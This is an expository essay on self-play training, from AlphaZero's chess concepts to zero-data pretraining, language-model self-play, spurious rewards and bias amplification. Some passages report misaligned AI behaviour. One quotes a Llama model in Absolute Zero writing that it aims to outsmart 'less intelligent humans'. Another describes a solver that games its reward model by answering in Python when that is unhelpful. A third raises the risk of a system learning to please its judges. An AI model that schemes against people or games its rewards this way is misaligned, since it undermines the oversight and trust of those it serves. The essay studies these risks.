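*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Given the rules and starting from random play, AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours, and it defeated a world-champion program in each. In chess it evaluated about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for its opponent Stockfish, so its strength had to come largely from what the network had learned about which positions were worth examining.

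### What people still supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go they gave AlphaGo Zero. It had the complete rules, including which moves are legal and what position results from each. Its network's layout matched the board's 19-by-19 grid. Its training also used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, which turns each training example into eight.

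The team even had to choose how to define winning. Chinese, Japanese and Korean scoring are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory, and a program that plays at random can stop at any point. The team therefore used Tromp–Taylor scoring for training and kept the Chinese rules for matches.

The most valuable human contribution was probably the architecture. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games. Replacing the older type of layer with one from image recognition added over 600 Elo points, and combining the separate networks for moves and scores added around 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97 per cent of games. These engineering choices greatly improved a system trained without any human moves, but neither contains any opinion about how to play Go.

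People also tuned the search settings with an automatic procedure that looked for the best results in self-play. They chose among versions by a fixed rule, under which a new network replaced the current one if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against it. Nobody could reject a network because its choices looked strange, as the hospital's medical director could.

Some of the built-in knowledge turned out to be unnecessary. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero slightly outperforms AlphaGo Zero without exploiting Go's symmetries.

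### Human concepts without human games

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered common corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. It learned ladders, long sequences of captures that human beginners encounter almost immediately, only late in its training.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined how far this resemblance goes inside the network. They expressed human chess concepts as functions that compute a number from a position, such as how safe the king is or whether a player can capture the opposing queen. Many of these functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the team wrote 116 more. They then fed positions from human games to AlphaZero's network and trained a linear probe for each concept, at every layer and at many stages of training. The team used the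 human games only to test the network, which had learned from games against itself.

For concepts with a continuous value, they scored a probe by

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

An r² of 0 means the probe predicts no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is always exactly right. The r² for Stockfish's overall judgement of who stands better exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. Many concepts were easier to read from the inner layers than from the raw board, so the network was doing some of the computation needed to find them.

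McGrath and colleagues also estimated how much each type of piece contributed to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. After 128,000 training steps, the values were close to those human beginners memorise. AlphaZero learned the value of the pieces first, as people do, and learned about king safety and mobility later.

AlphaZero learned that a queen is worth more than a rook by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, because a player who doesn't know this loses. A system can therefore develop a concept that people also have because the task makes it useful, so finding the concept in the system doesn't prove that it came from people. This is also true of a system trained on human text, where a probe can't distinguish a concept learned from the text from one learned because the task made it useful.

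Choices that the task leaves open are better evidence of where a system's habits came from. Nearly all recorded chess games from before 1800 begin by moving the king's pawn two squares. First moves have since become more varied, and the uncertainty about them rose from 0.33 bits to 1.87 bits by the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero instead began with 20 equally likely moves, or 4.32 bits, and narrowed them to about 3 or slightly less.

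In an old chess opening called the Ruy Lopez, human players long thought the Berlin defence slightly worse than the usual reply, a small pawn move. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with different random starting values. Two of the networks gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. In theory, the two replies are about equally good, and each network's preference depended on chance. If all four networks had shared the old human preference, one might have suspected that it had somehow influenced their training.

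McGrath and colleagues discuss the probes' limits. A probe may detect something that only correlates with the human concept. The researchers examined positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong, and in all twelve where it was far too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. The two programs search differently, so it is useful for AlphaZero's network to register a capture that Stockfish handles through search. The probe had detected something close to Stockfish's judgement but not identical to it. The probes could hardly detect some other concepts, many of them about pawns. Since every concept on the list came from people, the method could not discover one that people lack.

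### Concepts that were new to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for the concepts that such a list leaves out. They took positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and for each they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with continuations that it rejected. They assumed that some concept explains the preference and that it corresponds to a direction in the network's internal vectors. To find it, they looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute entries that satisfies

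v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's representation of a position in the preferred line and z⁻ of one in a rejected line. If the concept is something AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality points the other way.

This produces many vectors, most of them useless. Schut and colleagues first kept only the vectors that could teach something. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This requirement removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest for lack of novelty. To judge novelty, they compared how accurately they could rebuild each vector from representations of 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and from the same number in human games. They counted a concept as new if the AlphaZero positions consistently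 gave a more accurate reconstruction.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each received three or four concepts with four puzzles for each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved the same number of new puzzles. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
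| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but one improved by only a single puzzle, and no comparison group of grandmasters practised on ordinary positions. The later puzzles may simply have been easier, or the players may have got used to AlphaZero's general style of play, since an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues did run such a comparison on their artificial student, which improved much less when they taught it with random positions from AlphaZero's games.

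The players' comments make the result more convincing than the counts alone. In one position, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance and then retreats the bishop. Grandmasters know this trick, but here the weakened pawn makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The sacrifice brings no immediate attack, and White just goes on developing pieces. The grandmaster had chosen the natural move, which places the bishop on its final square at once. The sacrifice fails without the provocation. This player found none of the four solutions for that concept at first and two afterwards. Another player failed to learn a concept about valuing space over material.

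Schut and colleagues suspect that rules of thumb limit human chess players. Beginners learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety, and experts keep looking for moves that fit these rules. Because the rules work well on average, the positions where they fail are hard to notice. If this explanation is right, self-play avoided a systematic human error in a game that people had studied for centuries.

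### Self-play without a game

A system learning chess has perfect rules and can run as many experiments as its computer allows, but no one has a complete set of rules for something like the human knee. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tried to extend self-play beyond games by training a network to predict sequences of every kind without giving it any natural sequences to learn from. Most earlier self-play with language models, including Absolute Zero, started from a model already trained on human text, whereas this network started from random parameters.

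Two networks learn together. The generator writes short computer programs, and a universal computer runs them. The programming language has eight basic instructions and no possible syntax errors, so every string of instructions does something. For instance, the program

+[.++]

adds 1 to an empty memory cell, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds 2, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The second network, the learner, receives only the output and has to predict each byte (a number from 0 to 255) from those before it. It never sees the program.

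After each round, the learner takes one training step on the new outputs and the generator takes one towards programs that earned a high reward. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding outputs that the learner finds difficult. But random bytes are as difficult as anything can be, and there is nothing in them to learn. They settled on a reward for learning progress:

r = | ∇L(y) · P(θ_half − θ_now) |.

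The gradient ∇L(y) describes how each of the learner's parameters affects its penalty on the output y. The difference θ_half − θ_now shows how the parameters have changed since the halfway point of training so far, and P rescales each one according to the step size the training algorithm uses for it. The reward is high when learning from the new output would change the same parameters that recent learning has changed.

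Suppose the learner has only two parameters, its recent change is (3, 0), and there is no rescaling. An output with gradient (2, 1) gets a reward of 6. An output with gradient (0, 5) would change the learner more, but it gets no reward because it is unrelated to what the learner has been able to learn. An output that the learner has already mastered has a gradient close to (0, 0), so it gets almost no reward. The reward therefore favours programs a little beyond the learner's current ability.

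A penalty also discourages the generator from straying far from a fixed distribution that makes short programs more likely. Solomonoff induction has the same preference for short programs, and Cowsik and colleagues describe their method as an attempt at an efficient, computable approximation to universal prediction. To stop the generator from forgetting, each round mixes newly generated programs with old ones and with slightly altered copies of programs that did well.

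### What the learner could predict

Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on web text, images, speech, melodies, DNA, formal proofs and computer code, all converted to bytes, without any further training. For each type of data, the penalty fell as they spent more computation C on self-play, and it roughly followed the curve

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b).

E is a floor that more computation cannot lower, and b determines how quickly the rest shrinks. For web text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the penalty above the floor. The exponents are broadly similar to published ones for models trained directly on data of each type:

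| Data | Self-play | Training on such data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Audio (8-bit) | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Formal proofs | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

An exponent measures how fast a learner improves, and a learner that improves quickly may still predict badly. In a comparison of rewards using models with one million parameters, the standard version of self-play reached 5.34 bits per byte on web text. An even guess among all 256 possible byte values scores 8 bits, and 5.34 bits is as uncertain as an even guess among about 40 characters. The small model had not learned English, but it had picked up some regularities of text, perhaps that some characters recur and that sequences repeat.

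Cowsik and colleagues tested whether the generator contributes anything by replacing it with fixed random sampling from the same programming language. The learner then improved much more slowly. In the one-million-parameter comparison, the learner trained on random programs scored 7.75 bits per byte on text, barely better than the 8 bits from guessing uniformly among all byte values. On DNA it scored 3.02 bits, about the same as guessing uniformly among the eight symbols in the data, while self-play reached 2.29.

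The programs explain part of the difference. By round 512, the generator had written programs that print Fibonacci numbers and geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The team found none of these among 164 million randomly sampled programs, only arithmetic sequences like the one above. Random sampling can in principle produce any program, but it produces interesting ones so rarely that this range is of little use to a learner.

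They also compared self-play with training on artificial grammars, which are random sets of rules that build sequences out of nested parts. The grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, and considerably worse for images, music, audio and speech. One would expect this from the no-free-lunch argument. People chose grammars because language has nested structure, and assuming that structure helps where the data has it.

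Self-play also trained the learner to pick up a new task from examples in its input. It could reverse strings and look up pairs in a list with almost perfect accuracy. When the task was to add two bytes, it first copied earlier numbers, and its predictions became less certain after several wrong answers. It got the lower half of the sum right after seeing about four examples and the upper half after about eight. Models trained on grammars or random programs failed most of these tasks.

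An earlier experiment by Peter Bloem, *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), had a similar result. As Cowsik and colleagues describe it, Bloem trained models on the results of repeated random computation, and larger models predicted real-world data better, again without having seen any. The training also sped up later learning from natural data. Unlike Bloem, Cowsik and colleagues used a source of sequences that adapts to the learner.

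### Universal structure and contingent facts

How can a network that has seen only the output of little programs predict anything about speech or DNA? Cowsik and colleagues answer by dividing what natural data teach into two kinds. Universal structure consists of patterns that turn up in many different sources, such as repetition, nesting and copying. Contingent information is particular to one world, such as which sounds a language uses or what the capital of France is. They write the penalty as

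L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ,

where N is the size of the model, D_c the effective amount of contingent information available to it, D_u the amount of universal structure, and the other letters are constants. Self-play increases only D_u. The third term therefore stays where it is, as a penalty that no amount of self-play removes, while the fourth keeps shrinking.

Ordinary pretraining increases both contingent information (D_c) and universal structure (D_u), so both contribute to its improvement. Self-play increases only D_u but improves at a similar rate, so Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that universal structure accounts for an important part of what models gain from more natural data. This is an attractive suggestion, but so far the formula only describes the results and does not test them independently. Nobody measured D_c or D_u separately, and reproducing the observed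 curve requires assuming that self-play produces universal structure at a suitable rate. Taken literally, the formula also fails for this experiment, because the third term would be infinite with no contingent information.

The distinction doesn't depend on the formula. A program on an isolated computer cannot discover whether a knee injection works, because the injection could work or fail without any change in mathematics. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that a system can learn facts about a particular world only by interacting with it, and they do not present their method as a replacement for natural data. Human prejudices are also particular to our world, so a system that has had no contact with people cannot have absorbed their opinion of nurses, but it has not learned that nurses exist either.

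A more practical use is to train first with self-play and then with natural data. In a test with a 24.4-million-parameter model, this reduced the audio data needed to reach convergence from 496 million tokens to 320 million, and the image data from 588 million to 421 million. These figures exclude the self-play itself, and the accuracy advantage had mostly disappeared by the end of training. Training on natural data also reintroduces human input.

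All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and it is unknown whether the trend continues in larger models. Cowsik and colleagues think larger models may need a more expressive programming language, so that the generator can reuse what it has already produced.

"Zero data" also needs some qualification because, although the learner never trained on natural data, the team chose settings such as the learning rate by checking which ones gave the best predictions on web text and DNA. They call this "limited leakage", and a rough calculation supports that description. If they had compared 1,000 combinations of settings, the choice could have conveyed at most about 10 bits, far too little for any detailed picture of human opinion. Choosing settings this way could still have made the results on natural data look somewhat better.

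Other human contributions are harder to measure in bits. Cowsik and colleagues chose the reward after trying several at small scale, and the choice mattered a great deal. They also added ten shortcuts to the programming language for operations common in human-written programs, because these seemed to make self-play more efficient. The shortcuts bring a small amount of human programming experience into a system meant to start from nothing, but they do not explain self-play's advantage over random sampling, because the methods it was compared with had the same shortcuts.

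### Learning from the world instead of from people

A system could learn facts about the world from its own experience rather than from human writing. David Silver, from the AlphaGo Zero team, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future systems to learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and observations. In their view, human data cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made, and a system that imitates human reasoning inherits the mistaken assumptions of its time. A system trained to reason like the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. They say a system has to interact with the world to discover such mistakes.

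Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from measured consequences instead of a rater's opinion of an answer. If a person asked for help getting fitter, the system would learn from their heart rate, sleep and step count. For the hospital, the reward might be how far patients can walk six weeks after treatment. The reward would then no longer depend on the doctors' faith in the injection, and a system that gave the injection to some patients and not to others could discover that it does nothing.

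People would still decide which patients to include and whether walking distance matters more than pain. Learning from experience is also much riskier in a hospital than in Go, where AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when systems act on their own for long periods, and that systems may be harder to interpret if they move away from human ways of thinking. They reply that such a system can detect when its behaviour causes distress and adapt, and that people can correct its reward as they go. These safeguards rely on human judgement again, with the risk that the system learns to please the people judging it. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience.

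## Self-play that starts from a language model trained on human text

Self-play that starts from a base model is often called "zero data" too, but the label applies only to the last stage of training, for which people write no problems or answers. The model starts that stage with everything it absorbed in pretraining, including, in the hospital's case, the textbooks' praise for the knee injection.

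The "Zero" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, meant that training skipped the step in which a model imitates demonstrations. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this setting as reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, with no worked reasoning from people or other models to copy. People still supplied the questions and the reference answers, which Zhao and colleagues set out to remove as well.

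### How Absolute Zero sets its own problems

In Absolute Zero, one model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and a code executor runs the program to get the output. As solver, it receives some of these parts and has to supply the rest. Take a program that adds up the digits of a number, with input 407 and output 11. In a deduction task, the solver predicts 11 from the program and the input. In an abduction task, it looks for an input that gives 11. The executor accepts 29 as well as 407, because it checks the answer by running the program on it. In an induction task, the solver receives several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that the executor tests on further pairs.

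The executor checks the answers, so no person or reward model judges them. It also rejects proposed programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs on two runs.

The proposer earns a "learnability" reward, which depends on the solver's average success rate s over several attempts:

r = 1 − s if s lies strictly between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is 0 or 1.

The proposer earns nothing for a problem that the solver always or never solves. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of the solver's attempts that fail, so one success in eight attempts earns 0.875 and seven earn 0.125. The formula gives the highest rewards for problems that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours problems of moderate difficulty. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, and both roles lose points for badly formatted output. The only example the team supplied at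 the start was a program that returns its input unchanged.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. With self-play, a 7-billion-parameter version specialised in code rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics benchmarks. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. In mathematics alone, the self-play model rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Three of the models trained on curated mathematics problems still scored higher in mathematics, the best of them reaching 45.8.

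Several details suggest that the gains depended heavily on the base model's existing abilities. They grew with its size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. A model from Meta's Llama family, which was weaker to begin with, gained only 3.2. Zhao and colleagues also tried training the model only to solve problems, and merely prompting it to propose them. With this method, the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.4 points less than the 7 it gained with the full method, so it could write useful problems without being trained to. One of its proposed programs computed the area of a triangle by Heron's formula, which it had presumably learned in pretraining.

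The Llama version also produced some disturbing reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues call the "uh-oh moment". In one case it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The proposer gets a higher reward for problems that the solver usually fails to solve, which may explain the talk of outsmarting. But none of the rewards referred to people, so the remark about less intelligent humans more likely came from Llama's earlier training. Without a comparison with the same model before self-play, it is hard to tell whether self-play made such remarks more common. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a system that sets its own problems still needs human oversight.

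### Where the tasks, answers and judgements come from

A code executor is of little use for questions that no program can settle. Later systems replaced it with other judges, some of which bring back human input.

| System | Starting model | Who writes the tasks | Reference answers | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Base model | People | From people | Comparison with the reference |
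| Absolute Zero | Base model | The model | From running code | Code executor |
| R-Zero | Base model | A copy of the model | Majority vote of the solver's answers | Comparison with the vote |
| Language Self-Play | Model tuned to follow instructions | The model | None | Ready-made reward model, plus scores from the starting model |
| J-Zero | Base model | A copy of the model | None | Ready-made reward model, updated during training |

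Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the executor but stayed within mathematics. They trained two copies of a base model, a challenger that writes problems and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the reference, with no other evidence that it is right. If p is the share of answers that match the reference, the challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for repeating itself, so it earns most when half of the answers match. The solver then trains only on problems where three to seven of the ten answers match. They report that a model with 4 billion parameters gained 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks, though their main table implies 7.4.

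Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, applied self-play to open-ended requests. They started with a model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, so it contained more human input than a base model. A ready-made reward model scored the answers. The starting model also scored them against a checklist written by the team, which included whether the user would probably like the answer's form and style. The self-trained model won 40.6 per cent of comparisons with the starting model, against 40.9 per cent for a model trained on human-written requests. (A model compared with itself would win a third, with the rest split between ties and losses.) Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that, without a verifier, the quality of the reward model's judgement and what people know about the physical world limit what the method can achieve.

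In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tried to raise that limit by training the judge too. Training the judge on its own rankings could reinforce its biases, so they trained it on preferences based on how each answer was produced. The judge learns to prefer the solver's answer over the challenger's, because only the solver is trained to answer well. It also learns to prefer an answer assembled from solved subproblems over one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

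These rules are not always right. When Chu and colleagues asked another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to compare the answers, it preferred the assembled answer in only 21.1 per cent of cases in the first round, but in most cases from the fourth round on. Its agreement with the other rule fell from 87.9 to about 66 per cent as the problems got harder. Claude Opus 4.8 also learned from human text, so its agreement is not independent of human judgement.

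J-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model gained 9.47 points on benchmarks with checkable answers and 11.23 on open-ended ones. With a fixed judge, those gains were 1.66 and 4.44 points smaller. Most of the improvement was therefore possible with a reward model that other developers had already built, using preference data that people and AI systems selected together. Chu and colleagues also stopped training each method when its average score began to fall and kept the best version, so human-made benchmarks influenced which version they kept.

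Facts recorded by people can re-enter training in a similar way. *Dr. Zero* (2026) presents a system that trains itself to answer questions with a search tool. It does this "without training data" in the sense that people write none of the questions or answers. But search tools mostly return text that people wrote, so the system inherits gaps in that text, such as the missing trials of the knee injection.

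### Improvement under random rewards

If self-training mainly draws on what the base model already contains, a poor reward might work almost as well as a good one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. The training method samples several answers to a problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 rose by 29.1 percentage points when the team rewarded correct answers, by 24.1 when it rewarded only wrong answers, and by 21.4 when a coin toss decided each reward.

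Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the same treatment, and Shao and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining are the reason. They note that the Qwen model wrote Python in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others. Training raised the share with Python to about 90 per cent or more, even when the rewards were meaningless. This increase can explain only part of the gain. If accuracy for each kind of answer stayed the same, moving from 65 to 90 per cent would add about 8 points, and moving to 100 per cent would add 11.5.

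The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that random rewards can favour a particular habit because of clipping, a limit on how far one training step can change the model's probabilities. According to the paper, a side effect of this limit is to strengthen whatever the model already does often.

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the model's pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same split between Qwen and Llama. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable verifiers, summarises the evidence for contamination. Given 60 per cent of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The original experiment also suggests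 contamination. On problems from a 2025 contest, written after the models' training data ended, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* notes that the usual test format doesn't suit the Qwen base model, so the test probably underestimates its accuracy before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim of better reasoning, the trained model should at least beat a base model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

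*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects both main explanations, arguing that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains and that models outside the Qwen family also improve. It attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model, since a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers for the coin flip to reward.

### Whether training adds abilities or brings them out

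Shao and colleagues think their results support the idea that this kind of training, at the scale of open research projects, brings out abilities the base model already has. They cite Yue and colleagues (2025), among others, for the same view. Yue and colleagues ask whether the trained model can solve any problem that the base model would not solve given enough attempts. A model with a 2.5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training then makes it succeed on the first attempt, the model has become much more useful but, by this test, has not gained an ability.

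The distinction matters less for the hospital than it may seem. Suppose one in forty of the base model's answers is against the knee injection. Self-training could make that the usual answer without adding any knowledge. But the training needs a way to select that answer, and neither a majority vote nor a reward model trained on doctors' preferences would select it.

The most informative reply from 2026 is Mao, Yu and colleagues' *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They tested published versions of the language model OLMo 2, saved throughout its training, on arithmetic problems they generated themselves. In the version saved after 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of pretraining, at 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5 per cent by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. OLMo 2's developers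 then switched to selected, higher-quality material. After only 5 billion tokens of this material, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, and four of the eight runs reached between 59 and 77.5 per cent.

Because the problems were newly generated, contamination cannot be the whole explanation. To test the idea that accurate models simply have fewer wrong answers to reward, Mao and colleagues trained the last two versions on identical stored answers with identical coin tosses. The later version still gained more on average. When it trained on the earlier version's answers, its sixteen runs gained an average of 4.5 points, but a single run that went from 13.5 to 80 per cent accounted for 66.5 of the 72 points in total. The difference was broader when both versions trained on the later version's answers, with the later version gaining an average of 13.7 points and the earlier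 one 2.9.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy in the best run with random rewards rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. Since the prompt contained no problem, the instruction must have triggered something the model had already learned.

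They also prove that a random reward gives the model no information about which answers are correct. The proof assumes that nobody uses the correct answers to choose among runs or decide when to stop. Reporting the best of 32 runs legitimately shows what is possible, but a developer would need the correct answers to find that run. The gains are also unreliable. Across twelve versions from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions had a gain of more than 10 points.

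*Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as unresolved because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping. The experiments consistently show that what a model learned before self-training strongly affects what it gains. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites further evidence, from Morris and colleagues, that training with verifiable rewards activates or rearranges existing abilities more than it adds knowledge. A long enough run with a reliable verifier may still add a great deal, since AlphaZero began with no knowledge of good play and found ideas that grandmasters lacked.

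### What information theory settles

Let H be the human source, meaning what people believe and have written, B the base model, and S the model after self-training. If self-training uses only the base model, random numbers and computation, then H can influence S only through B. It follows that

I(H;S) ≤ I(H;B),

where I is mutual information. This is the data processing inequality. It implies that a self-trained model cannot contain more information about doctors' opinions than its base model did. But the inequality sets no minimum. Self-training that changed nothing would preserve all the inherited information, and a reward for predicting what a Python program prints gives no particular reason to change what a model associates with nurses.

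Absolute Zero roughly meets the condition, since a program's output doesn't depend on what doctors believe. The executor adds information, but only about programs. Language Self-Play and J-Zero don't meet the condition, because a reward model trained on human preferences gives H a second path to S.

Even when the inequality holds, a bias can become much stronger. Imagine two equally likely worlds, one where the medical literature praises the injection and one where the literature dismisses it. A base model outputs "it works" in 60 per cent of its answers in the first world and 40 per cent in the second. This tendency identifies the world, so the model's parameters contain 1 bit of information about it, but a single answer provides only about 0.03 bits. Now suppose self-training makes the model always give its more common answer. A patient in the first world is then told every time that the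 injection works. The parameters still contain only 1 bit about the human source, as the inequality requires, but a single answer now provides all of it.

Mao and colleagues similarly distinguish the information a model contains from the information a limited procedure can extract from it. Computation can increase how much the procedure extracts without changing what the model contains. They apply this to mathematical skill, but the argument could also apply to abilities that people don't want.

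### When inherited biases grow or shrink

Cognitive scientists use the term iterated learning for a chain in which each learner learns from the previous one's output. Ren and colleagues (2024) treat bias amplification in language models as a case of it. In the standard mathematical model, each learner combines a prior preference with what it observes. Suppose every learner starts out 60 per cent confident that the injection works and hears one statement from its predecessor, which matches the predecessor's belief only 55 per cent of the time. If learners adopt each belief with the probability they assign to it, the share of believers settles at 60 per cent, whatever the first learner thought. If they always adopt the likelier belief, hearing "it doesn't work" only lowers their confidence to 55 per cent, so they all believe the injection works, and the chain has turned a mild preference into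 a universal belief.

Self-training usually adds a step that selects among the model's answers, and the result then depends on which answers that step favours. Suppose 90 per cent of a model's answers wrongly endorse the injection, and each new model is trained on the answers that pass a check. If the check passes every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, the odds of an endorsement halve each round, and after four rounds 36 per cent of the answers endorse the injection. If the check is instead biased towards the doctors' opinion and passes endorsements twice as often as rejections, 99.3 per cent of the answers endorse it after four rounds. No check can help if none of the sampled answers is correct.

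Some habits grew in this way in the self-play experiments. With an earlier reward model, Kuba and colleagues found that their solver began to answer most requests in Python, even when this was clearly unhelpful, because the reward model scored such answers highly. Their final method made the model worse at the casual requests typical of chatbot users. They suspect this was because the model had practised on its own, more orderly requests.

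Repeated rounds of self-play can also make a model worse. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, every model's mathematics scores eventually fell. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored highest after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model after three. When Chu and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves, it peaked after two rounds, while J-Zero was still improving after ten. These experiments measured accuracy and the quality of answers, so they are only indirect evidence about prejudice. A model could get better at mathematics while its answers became more prejudiced about nurses, for example.

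If somebody extended R-Zero to medicine, its majority vote and selection rule might strengthen an inherited error or leave it uncorrected. If six of the solver's ten answers endorse the injection, R-Zero keeps the question and rewards the solver for endorsing it, which strengthens a slight leaning. If nine of the ten endorse it, R-Zero discards the question as too easy, so training doesn't address the error.

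## Measurements of human bias passed on through training text

A base model whose answers endorse the knee injection nine times out of ten may be predicting its training text well. Suppose that 90 of every 100 sentences about the injection praise it. A model that gives praise a probability of 90 per cent receives an average penalty of 0.47 bits, the lowest possible. A model that gave praise a probability of 1 per cent would receive a penalty of almost 6 bits, even if the praise were undeserved. Training therefore pushes the model towards the opinions of the people who wrote the sentences.

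A model can pick up a bias that writers never state outright. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that a model can learn a stereotype from text that never mentions women doing housework, if female names appear closer to words about family than male names do. Models also link words that rarely occur together. Resnik gives the example of *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae, which a model can connect because writers use the word "outnumbered" about both. Deleting every openly prejudiced sentence would leave indirect links like these in place.

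### The word-embedding association test

Before large language models existed, researchers measured such associations in word embeddings, which give each word a vector computed from the words that appear near it. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) tested a pretrained GloVe embedding, which has 300 numbers per word and was computed from 840 billion tokens of web text.

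They modelled their test on the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In that test, people sort words faster when they have to group flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when they have to do the reverse. For an embedding, the closeness of two vectors takes the place of speed. The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The association of a word w with two lists of words, A and B, is

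s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B.

If X is a list of flowers and Y a list of insects, the effect size is

d = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y).

Here is a small example with invented cosines:

| Word | Mean cosine with "love" and "peace" | Mean cosine with "filth" and "poison" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
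| tulip | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| wasp | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| flea | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The flowers average 0.2 and the insects −0.2, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.224, so d is 0.4/0.224, or 1.79. The maximum is 2, which would require all the flowers to share one score and all the insects to share a lower one. To test whether chance could explain a result, researchers regroup the words in every possible way and count how often the difference is at least as large. Four words allow only six groupings, so even complete separation would arise by chance one time in six. With 25 flowers and 25 insects, Caliskan and colleagues found an effect of 1.50, and chance would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in ten million.

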